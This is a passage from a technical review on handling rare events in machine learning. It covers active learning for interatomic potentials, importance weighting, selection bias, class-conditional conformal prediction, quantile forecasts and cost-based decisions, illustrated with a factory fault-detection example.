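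The enrichment was weaker in CaZrS₃. With the strict limit, short time windows around a proton jump contained 56% more DFT calculations than other windows of the same length. The method measures uncertainty in the energy of the whole system, and about 160 other atoms contribute to that. Rensmeyer and colleagues plan to use uncertainty in the forces instead, which would allow a separate limit for each atom.

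In LaMnO₃, the calculations stopped early in the first cool phase and resumed after the temperature jumped to 800 kelvin, when the crystal entered unfamiliar arrangements. The pretrained model had predicted the high-temperature structure even at 300 kelvin, and fine-tuning corrected this.

These simulations compare the fine-tuned models with the pretrained ones. They show that the method finds transition states more often than chance, but not how well the same number of randomly chosen structures would have worked.

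### Softening near transition states

Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study in which three widely used pretrained potentials tended to underestimate energies and forces at surfaces, defects and transition states. Researchers call this softening, because the model's energy landscape has lower barriers than the real one. Most of the pretraining data came from atomic arrangements close to equilibrium. In tests of how magnesium ions move through crystals, the models underestimated the energy barrier in more than 90% of compounds, with an average error of 0.34 to 0.49 electronvolts.

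Here, a lack of rare examples leads the model to overestimate how often the rare event occurs. A barrier that is 0.4 electronvolts too low makes crossings about 100 times too frequent at 1,000 kelvin, according to the formula above. The CaZrS₃ simulations fit this pattern, since protons moved far too easily in the pretrained model.

Because softening is systematic, a few labels can help a lot. In the same study, one DFT-labelled structure and a one-parameter correction reduced the error by 15% on average, and fine-tuning on ten structures reduced it further. But the members of an ensemble built from one softened model may all share its error, so low disagreement among them near a barrier is weak evidence that the predicted barrier is right.

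Active learning also can't select a transition that the simulation never reaches. One solution is to add an artificial force that pushes the atoms towards arrangements where the models disagree. In a simulation of proton transfer within acetylacetone, a small organic molecule, this force produced 90 transfers in half a nanosecond, while an ordinary simulation at the same temperature produced none.

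Softening can help with this search because a softened model crosses energy barriers more easily. Researchers can run simulations with it to collect high-energy arrangements, then label them with DFT. Chepkasov and colleagues tested this on a sulfur atom jumping into a gap in a MoS₂ crystal. Three rounds of simulating, labelling and fine-tuning recovered the correct barrier with 600 DFT calculations in total, while a single round with 600 did not. This suggests that repeating the loop can matter as much as the number of labels.

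Low average errors do not guarantee that such barriers are right. In another study in the review, models had very small test errors on 112 materials but predicted the wrong rare-event behaviour for about 9% of them. Some models missed a stable defect, and others predicted one that does not exist. About 300 further DFT calculations, chosen by uncertainty with a penalty on implausibly high energies, corrected one example of each error.

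### Does active learning beat simpler selection?

Active learning can require far less computation than labelling at regular intervals. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a lithium simulation in which active learning needed about 50 additional DFT calculations and never failed. Adding a structure every 100 steps took 1,500 calculations, and the simulation still broke down. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) also cites a comparison in which active learning gave lower errors than random sampling for the same amount of data.

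However, careful selection in a single pass can work about as well as active learning. For titanium hydrides, researchers grouped a large pool of structures by similarity and took examples from every group. A potential trained on 947 of these came within about 1 meV per atom of one trained on 2,077 structures from 28 rounds of active learning. In *Active Learning Strategies for Efficient Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials Across Diverse Material Systems* (2026), choosing structures for diversity was consistently the best or a competitive method, while the benefit of choosing them by uncertainty depended on the material.

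Starting from a pretrained model can matter more than how the training data is chosen. In a test on unusual silicon structures, models trained from scratch had a typical energy error of 10.6 meV per atom with randomly chosen data and 8.3 with data chosen by uncertainty. Fine-tuning a pretrained model lowered the error to 3.9. Some of the gain attributed to active learning may therefore come from pretraining.

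Fine-tuning on randomly selected structures can also make a pretrained model worse. In a study of sodium-based battery materials, this happened because the model lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Selecting structures that covered the whole pool evenly worked best.

Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that a fair test must keep the starting model, the training method and the number of labels the same. It should also measure the outcome that matters, such as the height of a barrier. Nair and Foppa add that random selection is often a weak baseline, because experts normally use their knowledge to choose experiments. If an engineer could find most cracks by inspecting parts from the oldest machine, active learning would have to beat that method.

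### Fifty rare frames in 100,000

Suppose a simulation has produced 100,000 frames, 50 of which show a rare transition, and the budget allows 500 labels. A random sample of 500 contains 0.25 rare frames on average, and 78% of such samples contain none.

Suppose the most uncertain 1% of frames (1,000) contain 30 of the 50 rare ones. Choosing the 500 frames to label at random from this group finds 15 rare frames on average, 60 times as many as choosing them at random from all 100,000.

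The labelled sample overrepresents the transition, which makes up 15 of its 500 frames, or 3%, although the true share is 0.05%. To correct this, the developer can weight each labelled frame by one divided by its chance of selection. Every frame in the uncertain group had a one-half chance of selection, so each labelled frame from that group counts twice, and the 15 rare frames stand for 30.

That number is right for the uncertain group, but it leaves out the 20 rare frames elsewhere, which had no chance of being selected. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, note that methods for correcting such estimates require every item to have a known, positive chance of being labelled. Many active-learning systems don't meet this requirement because they label everything above a threshold and nothing below it.

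The developer can meet the condition by spending 100 of the 500 labels on the other frames:

| Group | Frames | Rare frames | Labels | Rare frames found, on average | Weight | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 400 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| All others | 99,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.02 | 990 | 20 |

The weighted estimates now add up to 50, so the estimated frequency is correct on average. However, this leaves three fewer rare frames for training.

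A single estimate is still unreliable. In 98% of samples, the 100 extra labels include no rare frames, and the estimate is about 30. Most of the other samples include one rare frame, which counts as 990 and raises the estimate to about 1,020. Even with 20,000 labels outside the uncertain group, the estimate for that larger group would have a standard deviation of about 9. Weighting removes the systematic error from the selection, but the estimate still varies widely because the sample contains almost no rare frames from the larger group.

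### When to use the weights in training

The same weights can go into the training loss:

weighted loss = (1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ / qᵢ

Here N is the number of frames in the pool, Lᵢ is the loss on a labelled frame, and qᵢ is that frame's chance of selection. The sum covers only the labelled frames. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss over the whole pool. Nair and Foppa report that materials scientists have not yet studied such weighting systematically. They add that in large neural networks the uneven selection can sometimes reduce overfitting, so correcting for it may not improve the model.

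Weighting also gives up part of what the developer gained. In the example, a rare frame from the uncertain group has a weight of 2.5, while an ordinary frame from outside that group has a weight of 990, so the rare frames again have little influence on the loss.

A developer training a model to predict forces may do better without the weights. The correct forces in a frame don't depend on how the frame was chosen, and the extra rare frames help the model learn them. The developer still needs the weights to estimate how often the transition happens or the average error over the whole simulation.

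Training a classifier needs more care. In the uncertain group, 3% of frames are rare, both in the labelled sample and in the group as a whole, so a classifier that can recognise this group will correctly learn a probability of 3% for it. Otherwise, it may apply the 3% to all 100,000 frames and predict 3,000 transitions instead of 50.

Logit adjustment is the wrong correction here because selecting frames by appearance changed how each class looks in training. Applied to the first classifier, it would reduce a correct probability of 3% to about 0.05%. It is safer to check the probabilities on a small random sample kept out of training.

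### Labels spent on noise and outliers

More labels can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so selecting parts by total entropy can waste labels on those with ambiguous sensor readings. Selecting by disagreement between models reduces this problem.

Labelling effort can also go to outliers. Nair and Foppa warn that selecting structures only for how much a model can learn from them may favour badly distorted ones that rarely matter in practice. They recommend also checking whether a candidate is physically possible and typical of the cases the model will be used on.

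*Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) shows a benefit and a drawback of seeking unusual structures. The method selects training structures that are as varied as possible. With 800 structures, energy errors for carbon, silicon and salt were 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random sampling. But for carbon, forces and stresses were less accurate than with random sampling on a separate test set of mostly near-equilibrium structures. Chepkasov and colleagues report that mixing 80% varied structures with 20% ordinary ones resolved this.

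### Rare cases the model is confident about

In the example above, 20 of the 50 rare frames lay outside the uncertain group. If the model is confidently wrong about them, as it can be about an unseen subtype, later rounds may never select them. Rensmeyer and colleagues found that some LaMnO₃ structures had large errors despite low estimated uncertainty. They suggest that the eight networks may be too similar because all stay close to the pretrained weights.

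They also describe a cause of overconfidence that adding more networks might not fix. A small movement of atoms can change which electronic states are occupied, and this changes the forces in a way that current models can't predict from the atoms' positions. The first time such a change occurs, the model's uncertainty estimate will probably be too low.

Labelling a few random cases in each round gives only slight protection, as the 100 extra labels in the example showed. Selecting cases that differ from everything already labelled can work better if the model's features capture the difference.

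### Active learning for imbalanced classes

Uncertainty-based selection has greatly outperformed random selection in some recent classification studies. In *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance* (2026), the rare class is potentially habitable planets. Margin sampling, which selects cases where the two most likely classes have similar probabilities, reached a recall of 92.5%, compared with 45.9% for random selection with the same number of labels.

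The gain can come from a more balanced mix of classes. In *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025), normal X-rays were the less common class, at about 13% of the data. Selecting images by entropy gave an error rate of 6%, compared with 11% for random selection. With three classes (normal, moderate and severe), an uncertainty-based method raised the share of normal images in the labelled set from 13.7% to 30.5%. These results may not carry over to very rare events, because a class that makes up 13% of the data is much easier to find than one that makes up 0.1%.

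Other comparisons are less favourable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, tested several selection methods on imbalanced images and text. The table gives each method's accuracy on long-tailed data after labelling 10% of the examples, with every class counting equally.

| Dataset | Random | Lowest confidence | GALAXY | PriorAL | Pretrained model's knowledge only |
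|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 28.8% | 30.6% | 30.1% | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 7.5% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| PathMNIST (medical images) | 46.9% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 16.1% |
| AG News (text) | 62.0% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 7.0% |

*FunnelAL* (2026) reports that GALAXY, a method for rare classes, selects more balanced batches than ordinary uncertainty sampling. In these experiments, its gains over random selection were small, and it did slightly worse than random selection on AG News. On another imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, it scored 33.7%, compared with 38.9% for random selection.

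PriorAL, the paper's method, combines a large pretrained model with a small one by multiplying their probabilities. Where the combined prediction is confident, the small model trains on the pretrained model's answer, and humans label the cases that remain uncertain. The paper reports that PriorAL needs less than half as many labels as the best competing method. In the table, its clearest advantage is on the two CIFAR datasets, where the pretrained model already did better than the other selection methods. On CIFAR-10, adding human labels gave a lower score than using the pretrained model's knowledge alone.

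PriorAL also lowers the uncertainty score of any case that the pretrained model assigns to a rare class. If a class has a tenth as many predicted members as the most common class, its cases' scores fall to a tenth. This brings more rare examples into training without human labelling, but people check fewer of them. If the pretrained model often mistakes scratches for cracks, scratches can enter the training data labelled as cracks.

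*Exploring Active Learning for Semiconductor Defect Segmentation* (2025) instead raises the priority of rare classes by adding a rareness score to the scores for uncertainty and diversity. A pixel's rareness score is e^(−p), where p is the share of all pixels that the model assigns to the same class. The score is 0.99 for a class with 1% of the pixels and 0.41 for one with 90%. But a defect that the model labels as background gets the low score of a common class.

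### When the first round misses a kind of rare case

The loop needs some rare examples to start. If 1% of cases are rare, 37% of random samples of 100 cases contain no rare ones. If 0.1% are rare, 90% of such samples contain none. A model trained on a sample without rare cases has no examples of them to learn from.

Developers therefore often search for the first examples, for instance by keyword, but a search finds some kinds of rare case more easily than others. In Silcock and Löwe's example of news about contraception, the articles found with the keyword "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of the subject, even though the keyword seems precise.

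They tested whether active learning corrects such a bias, using two text collections in which the target class made up about 1% of the documents. The first labelled set had 50 target documents and 50 others. In the biased version, all 50 target documents came from one subgroup. They then added 100 labels in each of ten rounds, and repeated each test 25 times.

In a collection of news articles, the target class was world news and sport, and the first set contained only world news. In a collection of social media comments, the target class was hate speech against religious groups, and the first set contained only comments about Muslims. The table shows how much of the target class the final classifier found.

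| Selection method | News: recall on omitted subgroup | Comments: recall on omitted subgroups | Comments: recall on included subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Discriminative active learning | 91% | 55% | 53% |

Every active method beat random selection on the news articles, probably because sports articles are easy to recognise after a few examples. But both uncertainty-based methods did worse than random selection on the comments. Silcock and Löwe explain that a classifier trained on one subgroup of the target class can confidently place the other subgroups outside it, so an uncertainty-based method rarely selects them.

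That explains only part of the result, because least confidence also did badly when the first set covered all the subgroups, finding just 5% of the target class. With the biased set, it still selected about 27 comments from the omitted subgroups for labelling, compared with about eight expected from random selection, but collecting more rare examples did not by itself produce a better classifier.

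Discriminative active learning trains a second network to distinguish labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled documents that look least like the labelled set. Because it doesn't use the classifier's probabilities, it can still select documents from a subgroup that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Of the 101 target comments it selected, 94 came from the omitted subgroups.

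Its disadvantage is that most documents unlike the labelled set are outside the target class. On the news articles, it found 83 target documents, with lower precision than least confidence, which found 219. On the comments, no method reached a precision of 20%, so more than four in five flagged documents were false positives. The evidence comes from one small language model and two collections, only one of which showed the problem.

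Another way to search beyond the first examples is to divide the unlabelled cases into clusters. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) does this with online advertisements and chooses between clusters with a multi-armed bandit, a method that balances using options that have worked well with trying those it has tried less. In the factory, this method would send more inspections to groups of parts where inspectors had already found cracks, while still checking some parts from other groups.

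## Keeping rare outcomes in predictions

Labelling more rare cases can improve a model's probabilities, but software that reports only the most likely answer will still omit the rare outcome. To account for it, the software can list several possible answers, forecast a range, simulate several futures, or choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

### Split conformal prediction

A prediction set lists possible answers and should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets, and the split version works with any trained classifier. For 90% coverage, it takes four steps:

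1. The developer keeps n labelled cases out of training. These form the calibration set.
2. Each calibration case gets a score, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the true class.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, the set lists every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

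With 999 calibration cases, the threshold is the 900th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%.

The method works because, when the score of a new case from the same source is ranked with the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model usually produces larger sets rather than lower coverage. But the calibration cases must come from the same source as the new ones, so calibrating on records from another factory may not give 90% coverage.

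### How 90% coverage can leave out a rare class

The coverage guarantee for prediction sets applies to all cases together, not to each class, so the sets can meet a 90% target while missing every rare case. Suppose 990 of 1,000 cases belong to a common class and ten to a rare one. If the sets contain the true answer for 900 of the common cases and none of the rare ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Coverage of the common class is 90.9%, which looks normal.

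Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, express this trade-off as a formula:

rare-class shortfall = (common share / rare share) × common-class surplus

In the example, coverage for the common class is 0.91 percentage points above the overall coverage. Multiplying that difference by 99 shows that coverage for the rare class is 90 points below the overall coverage.

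The table compares one threshold for all cases with a separate threshold for each class. Both were tested on four collections of molecules, with a target of 90% coverage.

| Property to predict | Share of rarer class | Rarer-class coverage, one threshold | Rarer-class coverage, separate thresholds | Average set size, one and separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the enzyme β-secretase 1 | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 and 1.23 |
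| Crosses the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 and 1.26 |
| Triggers a cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 and 1.49 |
| Failed clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 and 1.75 |

The last row is based on only about 28 rare test compounds per run, but the overall pattern is clear. On the blood–brain barrier data, the shortfall also appeared with a network that takes molecular structure as input and with a frozen pretrained language model for chemistry. Ordinary calibration checks would not have revealed it, because the standard classifiers' average calibration errors were only 4 to 10 percentage points.

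### A separate threshold for each class

Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each class, so every class gets its own 90% guarantee. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested it on 15 imbalanced datasets, including one in which 0.17% of card transactions were fraudulent and another in which 1.7% of truck records showed a component failure.

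The experiments combined seven kinds of model, three calibration methods, ten random seeds and 15 datasets, for 3,150 runs in total. With a single threshold, coverage of the rare class sometimes fell below 1%. Separate thresholds raised coverage of that class by 61.7 percentage points on average. The runs are not independent tests because they share datasets, but the gain is large and agrees with the theory.

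Setting a separate threshold for each class requires enough calibration cases in every class. With eight cases and 90% coverage, the threshold's position among the class's ranked scores is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to nine. There is no ninth score, so the method has to include the class in every prediction set. The minimum is nine cases per class for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

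Even nine calibration examples give an unreliable threshold, because it equals the highest of their scores. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine fall within the lowest 80% of the class's scores, which would put the class's true coverage below 80%. The 90% guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

### Compromises for thousands of species

A plant-identification app may cover thousands of species but have only a few photographs of many of them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes two compromises between tiny sets of candidate species that omit rare ones and huge sets that include almost every species.

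The first changes the score. It divides the model's probability for each class by the class's share of the training data, much as logit adjustment does:

prevalence-adjusted score = −P(class given image) / P(class)

A single threshold on this score keeps the 90% coverage guarantee over all cases. If the probabilities are exact, no other method with the same average set size achieves higher average coverage across classes. However, the score doesn't guarantee any particular coverage for a rare class.

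The other compromise keeps the ordinary score but mixes the two kinds of threshold:

class threshold = τ × separate threshold + (1 − τ) × common threshold

Suppose the common threshold admits any species with a probability of at least 10%. A species with too few calibration images has a separate threshold of 1, which admits it at any probability. The mixed threshold admits that species at a probability of at least 1% when τ = 0.9, and at least 0.1% when τ = 0.99. The formal guarantee for overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but measured coverage stayed at 90% or above in the results below.

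Ding and colleagues fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on Pl@ntNet-300K (1,081 plant species) and iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 classes).

| Method, 90% target | Pl@ntNet: set size | Pl@ntNet: average class coverage | Pl@ntNet: classes covered at most half the time | iNaturalist: set size | iNaturalist: average class coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 52.5% | 38.9% | 10.9 | 84.9% |
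| Prevalence-adjusted score | 2.57 | 75.5% | 16.7% | 11.3 | 87.5% |
| Mixed thresholds, τ = 0.9 | 2.24 | 67.1% | 24.8% | 16.8 | 89.1% |
| Mixed thresholds, τ at least 0.99 | 7.58 | 85.6% | 9.8% | 55.8 | 94.7% |
| Separate thresholds | 780 | 97.6% | 0% | 7,430 | 99.2% |

On Pl@ntNet, the prevalence-adjusted score reduces the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180 and adds only one species to the average prediction set. The exact counts are uncertain because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images. For example, a species with one test image can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%.

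Set size matters because someone has to choose a species from the set. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert who always recognises the right species if it is in the set, and a user who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy depends only on coverage, but the random user will almost never be right when the set contains 780 species.

The score can also give chosen species extra weight. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk plant species, their coverage rose. The sets grew slightly, and coverage of other species didn't noticeably change.

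### Balancing common and rare groups

*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) divides the classes into two groups. The head group is the smallest set of classes that together hold a chosen share of the examples, here half, and the tail group is the rest. The paper's method, TACP, adds a penalty to the score of any head class that the model ranks low for an image, which removes unlikely common classes from the prediction sets. Maintaining 90% coverage overall then requires a looser threshold, which admits more rare classes.

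TACP was tested on versions of ImageNet-LT in which the calibration and test images were long-tailed too. With a 25-to-1 imbalance and the ordinary score, it reduced the difference in coverage between the two groups from 7.5 to 1.2 percentage points and increased the average set from 15.4 to 17.9 classes. Using one threshold for each group reduced the difference to 2.0 points with an average set of 17.2 classes, so most of the benefit did not require the penalty.

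Classes can still differ widely when the averages for two groups are equal. A softer version of the method scales the penalty by each class's frequency. It reduced the average gap between a class's coverage and the target from 18.9 to 16.0 points, but the sets grew from 15.3 to 37.6 classes. With a score that adds up the probabilities of higher-ranked classes, the gap fell by a similar amount and the sets barely grew, from 35.6 to 36.5 classes. Using a separate threshold for each class produced sets containing about 943 of the 1,000 classes.

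### Guaranteeing average coverage across classes

Neither the prevalence-adjusted score nor TACP guarantees a level of average class coverage. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, provide this guarantee by weighting the calibration cases. With K classes and N_y calibration cases in class y, each case in that class has the weight:

1 / (K × N_y)

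A class with two calibration cases then counts as much as one with 2,000. The threshold is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with that percentage raised slightly to correct for the class with the fewest cases. If one of 330 species has a single calibration image, the correction raises the required weight from 90% to 90.3%.

The table gives results for 857 iNaturalist classes that had enough images for reliable testing.

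| Method, 90% goal | Average class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 89.4% | 10.1 |
| Separate thresholds | 94.0% | 206.4 |
| Weighted calibration | 90.1% | 11.3 |
| Weighted calibration with prevalence-adjusted score | 90.1% | 7.5 |

The most common class here was only about ten times as common as the rarest, so a single threshold already came close to the goal. Weighting mattered more on a 330-species version of Pl@ntNet, where the most common species was about 100 times as common as the rarest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. Weighted calibration raised weighted average coverage to 90.1%, from 65.6% with a single threshold and the ordinary score.

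Average class coverage can be 90% even when the ten rarest of 100 classes have no coverage, if the other 90 have 100%. A class with no calibration cases also uses up part of the 10% error that a 90% guarantee permits, because the method treats its scores as infinite. In the full Pl@ntNet collection, 105 of the 1,081 species, or 9.7%, had no calibration images, so a 90% guarantee that weighted all species equally would leave almost no room for error on the rest. The developer can reduce the weight of the missing species, but their coverage then counts for less in the guarantee.

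### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Software needs a rule for acting on a prediction set. Under the rule Singh and colleagues use, the software acts on the answer if the set contains exactly one. If the set is empty or contains several answers, the software passes the case to a person, which is called abstention.

In the factory example, the result depends heavily on the type of prediction set. Suppose the model's probabilities are exact and the calibration set is large. Parts with the sensor pattern have a 9.1% chance of being faulty, and other parts have a 0.05% chance. The table shows the prediction sets at a 90% target.

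| Method | Parts with the pattern | Other parts | Fault coverage | Parts sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Empty | Sound | 0% | 0.5% |
| Prevalence-adjusted score | Faulty | Sound | 50% | 0% |
| Separate thresholds | Faulty | Sound or faulty | 100% | 99.5% |

With one threshold, the model gives "sound" a probability of 99.95% for nearly every part, so the threshold excludes any answer below that. Parts with the pattern get an empty set and go to an inspector, who finds half of all the faults even though the sets cover none. If the developer raises the coverage target to 99.7%, these parts get the single answer "sound" and pass, so the system finds fewer faults.

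With separate thresholds, almost every part goes to a person. Half of the faulty parts give the same sensor readings as ordinary sound parts, so covering 90% of faults requires listing "faulty" for every part with those readings.

The label "faulty" can also mislead. Under the prevalence-adjusted score, only 9.1% of the parts with that label are faulty. Coverage doesn't show how often the label is right because, like recall, it measures only how often faulty parts receive it.

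Singh and colleagues calculate the highest review cost at which abstention pays:

break-even cost = (error cost without review − error cost with review) / share of cases reviewed

Suppose passing a faulty part costs 20 units and scrapping a sound one costs 4. Without review, the cheapest policy is to pass every part, which costs 20,000 units per million parts because 1,000 of them are faulty. With one threshold, inspectors review 5,495 parts and prevent half of this cost, so review pays if it costs less than 1.82 units per part reviewed. With separate thresholds, the factory scraps 4,995 sound parts and reviews 994,505 others. This saves only 20 units before the cost of review, so review pays only if it costs less than 0.00002 units per part reviewed.

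Singh and colleagues report that separate thresholds with abstention significantly reduced expected costs across their benchmark under realistic review budgets. The comparison included fixed decision thresholds and other ways of rejecting uncertain cases. The break-even cost differed between datasets and would be far too low for the factory.

Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also found that abstention could turn a net loss into a net gain in drug screening. They assumed that a correct decision was worth 1 unit, a wrong one cost 5 and a laboratory test cost 0.5. But they counted only decisions about compounds in the rare class, so the result leaves out the cost of extra tests on compounds in the common class.

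### Quantile forecasts for extreme values

For a continuous quantity such as rainfall, a forecast can give quantiles instead of a list of classes. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay at or below 90% of the time. To train a model to forecast the quantile at level u, a developer can replace squared error with the quantile loss, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast:

loss = u × (y − f) if y is above f, and (1 − u) × (f − y) otherwise

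At u = 0.995, the loss for a forecast that is 1 mm too low is 199 times the loss for one that is 1 mm too high.

The earlier rainfall example had a 1% chance of 100 mm and otherwise no rain, and minimizing squared error gave a forecast of 1 mm. The 50%, 90% and 98% quantiles are all zero, but the 99.5% quantile is 100 mm. The storm appears only if the forecast includes a quantile level above 99%, so users need to choose the levels with the rare event in mind.

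Forecasters can test a 99.5% quantile forecast by counting how often the outcome exceeds it. If the forecast is accurate, this should happen on about 50 of 10,000 independent days, and the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. As with rare classes, small samples limit what the test can show. A conformal correction can add a safety margin based on past errors, but at the 99.5% level it needs at least 199 calibration days. Its guarantee also holds only on average, so the forecast may still be too low too often during the storm season.

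Forecasters can also use an ensemble to decide when to issue a warning. Suppose its members forecast an average wind of 25 metres per second with a standard deviation of 4, and winds above 30 count as a storm. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, about 11% of them are above 30. A forecaster who warns whenever the chance of a storm is at least 10% would therefore issue a warning, even though the average forecast is below the threshold.

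Nasim and Almeida (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Climate Extremes Using Fine-Tuned Time-Series Foundation Models*, tested uncertainty estimates as a way to keep rare outcomes in predictions. They fine-tuned Tiny Time Mixers, a pretrained time-series model, and compared Monte Carlo dropout on a fine-tuned model with an ensemble of fine-tuned models that had different training settings.

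Uncertainty estimates significantly improved the classification of extreme events over the original pretrained model. The ensemble was more stable and accurate than dropout, particularly for rare storms. Results depended strongly on the uncertainty threshold. The original model was not fine-tuned on the target data, so some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning.

The spread of such an ensemble mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, so the share of members above the storm threshold is not necessarily a calibrated probability.

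### Rare sequences in a simulation

A simulation that always takes the most likely next step can miss a rare outcome entirely. For example, if a common event leads to a rare sequence 10% of the time and to another common event 90% of the time, the simulation never enters the rare sequence.

Zhang, Herman and Chao (2026), in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, studied this problem in small brain-inspired networks. They trained each network on one sequence of 6,000 steps, in which rare events made up 20%, 10% or 6.7% of events. Each network then generated its own sequences without further input, which the researchers call replay.

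In the simplest form of the network, the strength of a possible next event j after event i is:

strength = log P(j) + log [P(i and j) / (P(i)P(j))]

The first term is the event's prior, and the second measures how much more often the event follows i than expected by chance. Suppose a rare event has a prior of 0.5% and follows i 10% of the time. Its association is 20 times chance, so its strength is −2.30 + 1.30 = −1.00, using base-10 logarithms. Suppose a common event has a prior of 5% and follows i 30% of the time. Its association is six times chance, and its strength is −1.30 + 0.78 = −0.52. The common event therefore always ranks higher, despite its weaker association.

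This happened in one of the two networks that the paper examines in detail. That network had learned the transition into the rare sequence, but the low prior kept replay among the common events. In the other network, replay visited rare events too often because it followed only the strongest transitions and skipped many common events. Rare events made up 10% of the training process for both networks.

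Adding random fluctuations to the strengths during replay moved both networks towards the correct frequencies without changing what they had learned. In a separate test with 20% rare events, a moderate amount of noise brought the frequency to within 1.4 percentage points of the true value, but more noise increased the error again. Noise also improved the mix of transitions between common and rare events, which is a harder test. At high noise, increasing the influence of the prior could restore the overall frequency of rare events but not the correct transitions.

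A result about random sampling helps explain this. If a program adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total, it chooses each option with exactly that option's probability. Too little noise favours the most likely option, and too much makes the options almost equally common. The network's noise had a different distribution and was correlated over time, so the network could only approximate the correct frequencies.

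Zhang and colleagues applied the same amount of noise to every event, whether the network had seen it often or only a few times, so the noise doesn't estimate uncertainty. They also used the true frequencies to judge which amount was best, and these are usually unknown in practice. The low prior came from the network's own short training sequence, so the study doesn't test transferred knowledge. If a model took a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 from another factory, perfect sampling would still simulate faults at that rate.

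### Choosing by expected cost

The expected cost of each action shows whether a rare outcome should change the decision about a single part. Suppose the factory can pass a part, inspect it or scrap it. As before, passing a faulty part costs 20 units, and scrapping a sound one costs 4. Inspection costs 1 unit and reveals whether the part is faulty. If p is the fault probability, the expected costs are 20p for passing, 1 for inspecting and 4(1 − p) for scrapping.

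| Fault probability | Pass | Inspect | Scrap | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (no sensor pattern) | 0.01 | 1 | 4.00 | Pass |
| 1.0% (pattern, borrowed fault rate) | 0.20 | 1 | 3.96 | Pass |
| 9.1% (pattern, local fault rate) | 1.82 | 1 | 3.64 | Inspect |
| 80% | 16.00 | 1 | 0.80 | Scrap |

The factory should inspect parts with a fault probability between 5% and 75%. The lower limit was 4.8% in the earlier example because that calculation counted inspection costs only for unnecessary inspections. With correct probabilities, this rule costs 15,495 units per million parts. With the borrowed fault rate, the model would pass every part, at a cost of 20,000 units per million, so the wrong prior adds 4,505 units.

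If inspectors misjudge 10% of faulty parts and 10% of sound parts, the expected cost of inspecting a part with the pattern rises from 1 to 1.55. Inspection remains cheaper than passing the part until the error rate reaches about 15%.

Uncertainty about the probability affects this calculation only through the average. In the earlier ensemble, four models gave a part a 0.1% chance of being faulty and one gave it 20%, for an average of 4.1%. Passing the part has an expected cost of 0.82, slightly less than an inspection. The developer must average the probabilities, because averaging the logits would give a fault probability of only 0.3%, and a majority vote would discard the 20% estimate.

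The disagreement can still justify an inspection, because the result also provides a training label. If that label is worth more than 0.18 units in better decisions about later parts, the factory should inspect this one.
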